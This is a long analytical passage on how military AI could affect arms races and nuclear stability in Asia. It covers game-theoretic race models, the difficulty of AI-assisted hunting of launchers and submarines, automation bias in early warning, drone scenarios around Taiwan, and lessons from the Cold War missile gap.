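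Stafford, Trager and Dafoe apply their result to the United States and China. If hostility grew while one of them led in some autonomous weapon, the other might field its best version before learning how to control it. Third countries could then reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gave up. Stafford and colleagues don't recommend either approach as a general policy and think that reducing hostility may work better.

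They also found that making a weapon safer can make a race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, the laggard stays out as long as its best system has more than about a 17% chance of disaster per use. If engineers reduce that chance to just below 17%, the laggard joins in and the overall risk jumps. Better testing of autonomous weapons could have this effect if cautious armies conclude from it that the weapons are safe enough while substantial risks remain. The problem is smaller at high enmity, because states are more likely to be using their riskiest systems already.

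None of this directly shows whether uncertainty makes states adopt military AI sooner. Capabilities are always public in this model, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager fix both budgets and entry, so their states can race carelessly but cannot spend more or stay out. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, found that countries tend to devote the most resources to a new weapon when they are level with their rivals. The leader outspends the laggard, and both spend more as the laggard catches up. This is compatible with reckless laggards, since a poor state can take large risks with a small budget. Koubi also found that rivals can restrict research by treaty only in the early stages of a race, before any major breakthrough.

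Total military spending may be a poor guide to technology races. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) reports that American military research spending doubled in real terms between 1981 and 1987, while the whole defence budget grew by 38%.

### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

Several models from 2026 examine hidden progress more closely. They describe AI companies, not armies, but the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, who developed two of them, think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

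In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms can restrain each other if both keep pace with safety research and each knows that the other will race if it does.

This threat weakens if a firm can hide its latest work. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development and each firm sees its rival's progress a year late. By the time its rival finds out, a firm that starts racing in secret will have gained a lead of six months of full-speed development, which the rival can never recover. When the danger is small, restraint fails however short the delay. When the danger is large enough, restraint can last despite any delay because racing is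 too risky even for the firm that cheats. Between these levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay is short.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each develop at full speed until they decide to stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. But if detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stops first makes no more progress while its rival, unaware that it has stopped, keeps developing and adding to the danger. Faster detection does not always help, since it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first when each has only moderate trust that the other is rational.

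Secrecy is mostly harmful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because firms can reward each other's restraint only if they can see it. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, states meet only once and have no restraint to protect, so secrecy can help by preventing a panic between close rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information would play a different role if states could make agreements. With military AI, a state could take a long time to detect a rival's advance, because it may first see the rival's new targeting software when the rival uses it in a war.

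A state may also reveal its progress by accident. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability in its system and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning helps others protect themselves, but it also suggests the laboratory is advanced, which may lead a rival to speed up. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

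Suppose 60% of the laboratories that find such a danger are advanced, and a rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance that it faces an advanced one is at least 40%. If the rival sped up after every warning, advanced laboratories would issue too few warnings to make speeding up worthwhile. Unless the rewards for reporting are high, advanced laboratories therefore withhold just enough warnings that 40% of those issued come from them, and the rival speeds up after some warnings but not all. Ding notes that the effect reverses if the laboratory's lead is too large to overcome, because news of the lead then discourages the rival. An army whose drones attacked the wrong vehicles would face a similar choice about whether to publish a report. The report might help other armies avoid the same fault, but it would also confirm that the drones choose their own targets.

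### Close and distant rivals in Asia

The predictions of these models for a pair of rivals depend on whether the weaker side could overtake the stronger by skipping its tests and safeguards. The United States and China are the pair most likely to meet this condition. The American lead is uncertain enough that a Chinese planner could believe a year saved on testing would close the gap in a particular system. If so, and if military AI is decisive, competing public demonstrations of capability could be more dangerous than neither side knowing what the other can do.

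North Korea could not overtake South Korea in this way, because it lacks the South's chips, engineers and computing power. India is well ahead of Pakistan in research capacity, although Pakistan could narrow the gap by buying Chinese systems. China's lead over India is probably too large for untested software to erase. The basic model favours openness when rivals are this far apart, because a weak state that knows the size of the gap would see that racing was pointless, and the leader could take its time.

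Japan's position is harder to judge because it would probably fight beside the United States. Japan may be far behind China on its own, but the alliance is not.

The basic model understates the danger from weak states, however, because it assumes that only the winner uses the technology. Both Koreas can field autonomous weapons, and an unsafe North Korean system could cause an accident even if the South's was better. Emery-Xu and colleagues address this in an extension where the loser's safety also affects the risk of disaster. Each state's precautions still reduce its own performance, but it now gets less of the benefit, so both take fewer. Giving the loser's choices equal weight lowers safety from 0.8 to 0.44, and so raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 56%, when neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, decisiveness is extreme, μ is 1.44 and η is 0.9.

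Both models also assume that a disaster hurts everyone, but many accidents with military AI would mainly hurt its owner, for instance when a drone attacks its own side. Stafford and colleagues tested this case and found that their main results still hold. Such losses do not always make the owner careful. As an example, Stafford and colleagues cite the more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the United States was rapidly modernising its aircraft.

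Adding competitors usually raises the risk. When capabilities are public, μ is 3 and η is 0.9, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 27% chance of disaster with two competitors and 37% with three. Pakistan, India and China are an obvious three-way case, but the formulas assume that all competitors are equally hostile to one another, whereas China and Pakistan are partners.

In the model, m measures decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead in development wins the race, and η measures the value of winning. A military AI technology can therefore be decisive in this sense without mattering much in war. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers are still looking for something that works, and high when they are improving a technology they already understand. Software that recognises vehicles from a drone is already well understood, so m may be high, but a slightly better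 version would rarely change the balance of power, so η is low. Finding missile submarines under the ocean would change the balance a great deal, so η is high, but m may be low because nobody knows which line of research will succeed, if any.

When rivals know they are tied, the calculation above implies full precautions unless m times η exceeds 2. Drone software with m at 10 and η at 0.2 (a product of 2) stays within that limit, as does submarine detection with m at 2 and η at 0.9 (1.8). For a technology with m at 10 and η at 0.9, the product is 9 and safety falls to 0.22. Tracking mobile missile launchers on land could move into this range because it threatens second-strike forces and, once the basic methods work, progress may depend mainly on adding satellites and computing power. These values are guesses, as no one has estimated m or η for any military use of AI.

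A race for most of these systems is unlikely to have a single winner. An army whose rival fields better drone software can copy the software, buy an equivalent or find a way to jam the drones, and then try again with the next update. Losing one round therefore does less harm than the models assume. The exception would be a capability that let its owner disarm a rival before the rival could catch up.

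## Technical arguments about whether AI rewards striking first

If one state could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a single attack, it would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, and the rival would have a reason to fire its weapons before losing them. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told Rodriguez that such an attack would require finding every weapon, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. AI might help with that search.

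### Finding and hitting a mobile launcher

A mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries a missile and can leave its base in a crisis. To destroy one, an attacker has to see it, recognise it, track it and hit its new location with a warhead. Fetter and Sankaran examine each step in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024) and find obstacles that better software alone would not remove.

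Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get about 30% of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather records for two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States. Satellite cameras could have seen all four at once less than 1% of the time.

Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud, but they used to cost too much. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office considered radar satellites costing about $1 billion each, 88 of which could have imaged a given area 75% of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million, but each scans only about a hundredth as much ground. Matching those 88 would therefore take some 8,800 small satellites and $44–88 billion, before launch costs.

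Asian networks are still far smaller than that. The Space Review reports that a Japanese company began receiving images from two ICEYE-built satellites in 2026, under a contract for four with an option for 20 more. A network of 24 satellites can help Japan watch ships but could not follow trucks across China.

Tracking a moving truck from orbit is also harder than photographing a parked one, because the radar has to separate the truck's speed from the satellite's, which is hundreds of times greater. According to TWZ's *Tracking Moving Aircraft Via Radar Satellites Instead Of Surveillance Jets*, satellites that track moving ground targets will be the last part of a planned American network to launch.

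AI helps most with recognizing launchers, since analysts could not examine so many images in time. It can also combine data from different sources. The Cipher Brief argues that if the other side has both radar and cameras, a launcher's crew can no longer rely on darkness, bad weather or camouflage, because the crew must defeat both sensors at once.

Even a tiny error rate produces many false targets when there are so many other trucks. In Fetter and Sankaran's example, software that mistakes one vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher could report about 100 false targets for every real one. With 100 launchers, that would mean 10,000 false targets, more than the 3,700 warheads in the American stockpile. A second sensor with the same error rate would cut the 10,000 to about one, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first sensor's, and a good decoy would fool both.

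Defenders have many ways to cause such mistakes. In the 1980s Soviet engineers worked on a mobile missile launcher disguised as an ordinary lorry. Researchers have since found that an image altered to fool one recognition program often fools others, so a defender can develop disguises using its own software. In 2021 the US Air Force showed an experimental program several missiles from an unfamiliar angle, and the program was right about 25% of the time but reported a 90% success rate. Such programs have since improved, but a defender can save its best disguises for a war, so the attacker cannot test against them beforehand.

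The last step is to hit the launcher before it moves. An intercontinental missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. In half an hour, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres, if it can leave the road. An attacker could cover the area with warheads, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take at least several dozen for each launcher. At three dozen each, attacking 100 launchers would take 3,600 warheads.

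The attacker could instead send new coordinates to a missile in flight. The United States has never equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Today's warheads also can't steer once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. An attacker would therefore need new missiles as well as new software.

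### Searching the ocean

Missile submarines are harder to find than trucks because radar and light barely penetrate seawater. A shallow, fast submarine makes surface waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. At a depth of 100 metres and a speed of five knots, a submarine leaves no detectable wave.

Magnetic sensors can detect a submarine's steel hull. Conventional sensors have a range of a few hundred metres, and Fetter and Sankaran think quantum sensors might eventually extend this to ten kilometres. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within range of Russia. Scanning this area once a day would take about 10,000 drones in constant flight if each carried a reliable sensor with a range of five kilometres.

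Asian submarines may have less room to hide. If Chinese submarines stayed in the South China Sea, which covers about 3.5 million square kilometres, the same calculation gives about 120 drones. But the drones would have to fly over waters that China defends, and no navy has such a sensor. Submarine crews could also release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys.

Submarines are easier to find at a narrow passage. Horowitz notes that Chinese missile submarines have to pass known chokepoints to reach the open ocean, and Fetter and Sankaran suggest that magnetic sensors could detect them at one of these, the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines. But a submarine travelling at five knots may be more than 600 kilometres away three days later. Trailing it would take a nuclear-powered underwater drone, since no other kind could match its speed and endurance.

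A commentary in Lawfare argues more simply that submarines would survive because they are small metal tubes scattered across a vast ocean. Their weapons can work with 1950s technology, so an enemy's lead in computing does little to disable them. This seems right for American submarines, but less so for those of a country that has only a few and keeps most of them in port, where satellites can find them.

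### A strike on 100 launchers

Suppose an attacker targets 100 launchers and has a 90% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. On average ten survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 1 in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰). If the chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99%, one survives on average and the chance of destroying them all is 37%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance against each. Seeing, recognising, following and hitting the launcher would each have to succeed about 99.97% of the time.

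In a real strike, failures would probably come in clusters, because the same software looks for every launcher and a disguise that hides one may hide many. The table compares independent failures with a shared flaw that, when present, gives each launcher a 50% chance of surviving. When the flaw is absent, the strike destroys every launcher.

| Average chance of destroying a launcher | Type of failure | Average survivors | Chance that none survive | Chance that ten or more survive |
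|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Independent | 10 | 0.003% | 55% |
| 0.9 | Shared flaw, 20% likely | 10 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.99 | Independent | 1 | 37% | almost zero |
| 0.99 | Shared flaw, 2% likely | 1 | 98% | 2% |

Shared failures make complete success far more likely in these examples, but they also add a risk of disaster. In the bottom row, the attacker has a 2% chance of facing about 50 surviving launchers. A reckless leader might accept that risk, but would have to believe the 2% figure, which nobody could check without fighting the war. An attacker in a nuclear war would also have no time to correct its software. American Patriot missile defences needed eleven software changes during the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi missiles broke up in flight in ways the designers had not expected.

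Missiles that survive a first strike matter less if the attacker can shoot them down after launch. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers missile defence essential to a disarming strike and says the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit. If ten missiles with one warhead each survived, the defence could fire four interceptors at each warhead and would have about a 66% chance of stopping all ten. If each missile carried three warheads, about ten of the 30 would get through. Decoys would make the defence less effective in both cases.

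pimpale thinks AI could change this by making weapons much cheaper to design and build. In this scenario, the United States or China has a large lead in AI in the mid-2030s and deploys about 100,000 interceptors in space, along with satellites that can find submarines and launchers. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* likewise considers a disarming strike nearly impossible today but possible by then. pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to prepare. The safest moment to attack would be in peacetime, when most launchers are in their garrisons and the attacker needs to find only a few submarines.

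The software part of this forecast may be too cautious. pimpale expected AI to finish multi-day programming tasks in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Building the factories and rockets is harder. A rival would probably notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit, and could build more missiles or dig tunnels in the meantime. pimpale replies that the leader's better AI would let it respond to each countermeasure faster than the rival could produce the next, though the leader would still have to manufacture whatever it responds with.

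### Which Asian forces are most exposed

China would be the hardest Asian nuclear state to disarm. It has silos, mobile launchers and submarines spread over a huge area, and it can study American recognition software and design disguises against it. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a technologically mature and determined state can offset these threats. In its 2025 paper on nuclear escalation, SIPRI also expects key parts of such states' second-strike forces to survive in the near term.

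North Korea is more vulnerable because it is small and its enemies are close. If a missile arrives in five minutes, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of only about 35 square kilometres, compared with more than 1,200 if the missile takes half an hour. Because the country is small, interceptors might even be able to destroy its missiles while their engines are still burning, which Fetter and Sankaran consider unworkable against China. The American military has funded research on software that looks for signs of a North Korean launch. North Korea can still use tunnels and decoys, and Russia or China could help it fool American algorithms.

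India and Pakistan also have small forces, and missiles fired between them arrive within minutes. However, neither has the satellites to watch the other continuously. Both keep most or all of their warheads off their missiles in peacetime. This makes a hasty launch less likely, but an attacker might look for storage sites instead of mobile launchers. If either government feared such an attack, it could move warheads onto launchers and spread them out, which would leave less time to correct a mistake in the next crisis.

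Ten surviving launchers would probably be enough to deter an attack, since each could destroy a city. But if an attacker had a 0.9 probability of destroying each launcher, a force of 20 would have only two survivors on average and a 12% chance of none. Small arsenals therefore have much less protection than large ones against a partly successful attack.

### Why suspicion is enough

An attacker needs to be almost certain of success, but a defender may respond to the mere possibility of it. A government that wants 20 launchers to survive any attack needs 40 if an enemy could destroy half of them and 200 if the enemy could destroy nine in ten. If it can't tell which is true, a cautious government will plan for 200.

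In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi (2026), a nuclear specialist in New Delhi, argues that fear of being tracked can push states to keep weapons on high alert even in peacetime. Sethi quotes a 2018 RAND report's warning that AI may be destabilising because it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty". But Sethi also argues that deterrence will survive, because no attacker can rule out retaliation. Both points can hold, since a government deterred from attacking may still frighten its rival into a build-up.

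India and Pakistan could follow this path without either acquiring the ability to disarm the other. If Pakistani officers suspected that Indian software could track their launchers, they might disperse the launchers earlier in a crisis. Indian analysts would then see launchers leaving their bases and have to decide whether Pakistan was protecting them or about to fire.

Another response to the fear of losing weapons is launch on warning, firing when sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. An attack on silos would then hit empty ones, but leaders would have to act on a warning that might be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that as nuclear powers move towards hair-trigger alert, they have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Building more launchers is expensive and alarms rivals, but it lets leaders wait for proof of an attack before firing.

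New technology can also make forces safer. Replacing a few large communications satellites with thousands of small ones would make it much harder for an enemy to cut leaders off from their weapons. Better satellite images could reassure a government that its rival has fewer missiles than it feared.

### Warning systems and time to decide

SIPRI distinguishes three kinds of nuclear escalation. A government may escalate deliberately, for example because it believes an attack is imminent. It may escalate inadvertently by crossing a line it didn't know the other side had drawn, such as by bombing a base that also houses nuclear weapons. Accidental escalation comes from a mistake or an unauthorised act. Better tracking mainly affects deliberate escalation, while errors in warning and decision-support systems could contribute to all three.

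In 1983 a Soviet warning system signaled incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. The system did not use machine learning, but Horowitz uses the case to show what could happen if an officer trusted AI more than Petrov trusted his computers. Engineers would have to train an AI warning system largely on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones, and an enemy might hack it or feed it false signals.

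It would be reasonable to doubt an AI system's warning of an attack, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system examines 1,000 ambiguous events a year and wrongly reports an attack in one of them. If a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, 99.9% of the system's alarms are false. If it raised a tenth as many false alarms, about 99% of its alarms would still be false. Yet because the system is right about 999 times in 1,000, its operators may learn to trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias.

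Defenders of AI in early warning reply that people also make mistakes, especially when tired or frightened. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that AI could make warning more accurate and reduce the chance of missing a real attack, which would make a surprise strike less attractive. Horowitz adds that armed forces want their systems to work and want to keep control of their most destructive weapons, so they have good reasons to test new software and keep people in charge. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

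SIPRI, however, worries more about people losing the conditions in which they can use their judgement than about their removal. A program can calculate where a missile will land, because physics determines its path, but it has a much weaker basis for judging whether a rival is bluffing. A leader who sees only the program's conclusion may not know that it depends on a guess about the rival's intentions.

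AI may also leave less time for these judgements. If armies find and attack targets faster, leaders may fear losing a conventional war, or the ability to give orders, before they can decide what to do. Horowitz suggests that this fear could lead them to adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. Sethi notes that President Kennedy chose a naval blockade in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis partly because it gave both sides time to find a political solution.

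By identifying a launch sooner, AI can also give leaders more time to decide, but it can save only the time that people and computers spend on analysis. American rules for launching land-based missiles under attack require both satellites and radar to detect the enemy's weapons. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a Russian ballistic missile would leave 14 minutes for a decision after radar detection, while a glide vehicle, which flies lower, would leave only two. Better software would not let radar detect the glide vehicle earlier, because the vehicle would still be below the radar's horizon.

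These minutes matter more in some states than in others. A mistake is more dangerous where missiles are ready to launch and one leader can order their use. SIPRI notes that China may require approval from a collective body, which could slow a mistaken decision. Such a body offers less protection if all its members rely on the same analysis.

### Shared networks and uncrewed nuclear weapons

Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, argues that the connections among technologies in Northeast Asia are more dangerous than any single technology. If North Korea launched a missile today, data from satellites and ground radars would probably pass through automated processing and several command networks before reaching a person. Japan's upgraded Type 12 missile can receive new target information by satellite in flight. A fault or cyberattack in one part of such a network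 can therefore affect warning, communications and weapons at once.

Suppose a satellite link fails during a crisis over Taiwan. The cause could be a software error, space weather or Chinese jamming, and American commanders may not be able to tell which. If the link carries missile warnings as well as orders to conventional forces, a malfunction or limited jamming could look like a Chinese attempt to blind them before a nuclear attack. Chinese officers could draw the same conclusion from an American cyberattack meant only to slow an invasion.

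Armed forces can reduce this danger by keeping nuclear networks separate or giving them several independent links, and they have reason to do so because they want reliable control. Ariga also thinks the new technologies intensify existing pressures without overturning deterrence. But a shared network saves money and lets forces exchange data quickly, so commanders who value reliability may still accept one. Horowitz, who is generally more optimistic, acknowledges that shared command systems could put nuclear forces at risk even in a purely conventional war.

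Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years, though its status is disputed. Such a weapon might appeal to a small nuclear power because a drone that stays at sea for months is harder to destroy than a submarine that keeps returning to port. But it might also malfunction or process an order incorrectly with nobody on board to notice.

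Most governments would probably reject a weapon that weakened their control. In 2016, the American general in charge of nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on the new B-21 because it would carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz considers this the usual attitude but calls Russia a large exception. A dictator might also see the matter differently, trusting a machine more than officers who could disobey an order or stage a coup.

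### Horowitz's argument about confidence

Horowitz tries to explain why the same technology could be dangerous at one time and helpful at another. In his model, the effect depends on the gap between how well people think a system works and how well it really works, and that gap changes as they gain experience.

At first, users expect too much of the system and stop checking its answers. In 2003, American Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft after trusting software that had misidentified them. Horowitz thinks AI is most likely to damage strategic stability at this early stage, because armed forces may trust it to detect attacks or believe it has given them a decisive advantage in surveillance.

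Accidents and disappointments then produce a trust gap, in which people keep judging the technology by its early failures even after it improves. Soldiers in one survey preferred air support from a plane with a pilot even when a drone had the same capabilities. At this stage, the main nuclear danger is that an army will reject software that could expose a false alarm.

With more experience, users reach calibration, where their expectations match what the system can do. They know when to rely on it and when to overrule it. Horowitz thinks training can speed this up. He also sees some value in slight distrust, since an officer who doubts a good warning system is less likely to start a war over a false alarm.

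Horowitz uses second-strike forces to explain why some states take more risks with AI than others. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from fast but unreliable AI in its nuclear forces, while one that fears losing its weapons may accept a higher risk of accidents in exchange for a faster response. He therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does.

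Horowitz also expects the greatest danger when AI is good enough to attract buyers but still has serious faults. If progress is slow, armed forces will wait, and if it is fast, engineers may fix the faults before the systems are widely used. Similarly, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that making a weapon slightly safer can persuade a cautious state to use it too soon.

Horowitz says it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how modern AI affects nuclear stability, because nuclear forces have only begun to adopt it. His three stages are a conceptual model, and some technologies never go through a period of hype. Russia fits poorly with his claim about second-strike forces, since it has thousands of warheads and has still pursued Poseidon. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because it considers its conventional forces inferior. That is plausible, but it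 means confidence in retaliation isn't enough to predict how a state will use AI.

AI may also change too quickly for officers to keep their trust in it matched to its reliability. They might spend two years learning one system's weaknesses and then receive an update with different ones. Two rivals can also be at different stages of this learning. If Chinese officers distrusted their warning software while American officers overrated their ability to track Chinese launchers, Chinese caution would not cancel out American overconfidence.

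China's nuclear build-up could have an unexpected benefit if Horowitz is right that confident leaders are less inclined to automate their nuclear response. With more missiles, Chinese leaders should be less afraid of losing them all. Horowitz raises the possibility that larger arsenals could reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. But the same missiles also encourage an American build-up, which has to be weighed against this benefit.

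### Drones and the first blow around Taiwan

In a conventional war, a first strike can be worthwhile even if some of the other side's forces survive. Whether AI makes one more attractive depends on how much would survive and what the surviving forces could still do.

Autonomy seems likely to help Taiwan against an invasion. A Chinese fleet would have to cross about 130 kilometres of water, and software can tell a ship from the sea much more easily than a missile launcher from other trucks. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of American forces in the Pacific, told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay an invasion while other forces arrived.

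Suppose Taiwan has 4,400 attack drones and China sends 200 ships, so that 22 drones can attack each ship. If each drone has a 10% chance of disabling its target, the drones disable about 90% of the fleet. If China destroys half the drones before they take off, the share falls to 69%, and if jamming also halves each remaining drone's chance of success, it falls to 43%. Losing 43% of the fleet would still be a disaster for the invader. But if half the drones were destroyed and each of the rest had only a 1% chance of success, they would disable about 10% of the ships, a loss China might accept.

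Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot and may make the drone useless, unless it can recognise a ship and continue its attack by itself. Small drones can also launch from many places, so China would have to find and destroy many stores and crews. But if Taiwan kept its drones in a few warehouses, a surprise attack could destroy most of them, and Taiwanese commanders would feel pressure to use them early.

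The case that AI favours the attacker rests first on speed. Ariga argues that where missiles arrive within minutes, as around Taiwan and in Korea, even small increases in speed can strengthen the advantage of moving first. Software that finds airfields, radars and command posts more quickly could let China hit many of them before Taiwan or the United States responded. Ariga cautions, however, that AI-enabled systems can still do less in battle than in demonstrations.

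Swarms could add to this advantage if they fight each other, because a modest first strike can have a large effect on the result. In equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. Two equal swarms of 1,000 drones would destroy each other. If one side first destroyed 300 enemy drones on the ground, it would win with about 714 of its own left.

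Lanchester's result applies less well if Taiwan's drones attack ships and China's attack launch sites, because the two swarms don't fight each other. Taiwan then needs enough of its drones to survive the first strike and reach the fleet, regardless of how many drones China has left. China could also use its drones to enforce a blockade instead of attempting a landing, which would make weapons that wait for ships near the beach less useful.

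Whether autonomy favours China or Taiwan depends partly on how many drones survive an opening attack, whether the survivors can find ships without outside communications, and how quickly each side can replace its losses. China's manufacturing capacity would help it in a long war, while hidden stocks on the island would matter more in the first days. No public test has combined surprise missile strikes, heavy jamming and a defended fleet at the scale of an invasion.

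Drones that can reach only the Taiwan Strait do not threaten China's nuclear forces. If American commanders instead tried to protect Taiwan by destroying missile launchers on the mainland, they might hit some that carry nuclear warheads. Chinese leaders would then have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether the United States was defending Taiwan or trying to disarm China.

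## Earlier arms races and what they show

Governments had to guess at the quality and number of their rivals' weapons long before military AI. In one well-documented case, the United States feared for about four years that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, when it was not.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then tried to forecast how many missiles would follow. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) includes a review of these forecasts by the analyst Howard Stoertz. The highest, from December 1957, allowed for 500 operational missiles sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 the agencies expected 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961. But Day's *Of myths and missiles* reports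 that the Soviet Union had four missiles in place. Emery-Xu and colleagues count 40 American missiles by 1961.

American analysts had monitored the missile's test flights, so they could estimate its range, accuracy and reliability. But they could not watch the factories or most of the territory where launchers might stand. A draft briefing from February 1961 called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and admitted that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers. The agencies gave numbers anyway because the threat seemed too important to leave without an estimate.

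The analysts estimated missile numbers from test flights by assuming that Soviet leaders valued the missile enough to build it quickly and in quantity. They also reasoned that failing to find launchers did not prove there were none. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to field only a few of the first model, which was very cumbersome, and to wait for the next. British analysts made better forecasts of Soviet intercontinental missiles from much the same raw intelligence, so missing data explain only part of the American error.

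Some American officers also came close to the truth. According to a history released by the Defense Department, a small group from several agencies reported in April 1960 that the Soviet Union had only one operational launch site, the test range at Tyuratam, which contradicted the official estimate. The agencies responded by setting up a permanent group to examine every site that the Air Force suspected.

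The U.S. Air Force, John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev all had reasons to prefer high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* notes that the Air Force's forecasts were consistently higher than those of the other services and benefited it as an institution, and that Kennedy relied on them in his 1960 presidential campaign. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. He may have gained some of the protection that ambiguity gives a weak state in Baliga and Sjöström's model, but the United States could respond by building more missiles, an option the model leaves out.

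New evidence, much of it from the first spy satellites, ended the scare. In September 1961, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut the agencies' figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put the number at about 50.

The American build-up continued anyway. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had thought 20 to 40 intercontinental missiles would be enough. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers on land and 656 launchers on Polaris submarines, according to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967).

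A false belief about the missiles the Soviet Union already had cannot explain most of the American build-up. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled telling reporters soon after he took office in 1961 that there was a missile gap, but in America's favour. The Kennedy administration still doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman missiles and tripled the rate of Polaris construction, and it did not cut back when the September estimate arrived.

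Doubt about future Soviet missiles explains more of the American buildup. McNamara defended the programme as a hedge in case the Soviet Union used its factories to catch up. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) quotes him advising Kennedy in December 1962 to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, "double it and buy it", because the estimates were so uncertain. There was also political pressure for a large force. The general in charge of American bombers and missiles wanted 10,000 Minutemen, Congress wanted a big programme, and one Pentagon adviser later said 1,000 was chosen because it was a round number. The missile gap supports the claim about uncertainty, but nobody can say how many of those thousand missiles the United States would have built with perfect information.

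In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Wohlstetter challenged the belief, which many Americans had drawn from the missile gap, that their government always exaggerated the threat. He compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber forces from 1962 to 1971 with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice, and the top only nine times. Beyond the intercontinental missiles already under way, the Soviet Union added on average three times as many as the middle forecast. Wohlstetter suspected that embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed officials towards underestimating Soviet forces.

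Wohlstetter also denied that a high estimate must lead to more weapons. A government may decide that responding to a large threat is futile, as McNamara did when he argued against a full missile defence. This is a fair objection to the claim that uncertainty automatically speeds arming. However, planners still prepared for larger threats when forecasts were low. In 1967, during one such period, McNamara said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case".

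### Sputnik and South Africa's bomb

Uncertainty alone does not explain arms races, since Sputnik revealed how far the Soviets had got and made the superpowers' competition more intense. Each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress and did not make speed a priority until after Sputnik. An American rocket exploded on the launch pad in December 1957, and a different rocket put a satellite into orbit in January 1958, less than four months after the Soviet one. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to illustrate their finding that rivals who discover they are close may race harder.

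But Sputnik also fed American fears of a missile gap, because the launch showed that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket but not how many it was building. A public demonstration can therefore confirm that a capability exists while making the remaining uncertainty more frightening. If China showed a drone swarm sinking a target ship, American officers would learn that the software could work in a demonstration, but they would have to guess how many such swarms China had and how they would cope with jamming.

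South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret from 1971 until it dismantled its bombs in 1990 and 1991. It assembled its first bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race, because South Africa's rivals did not know how far behind they were.

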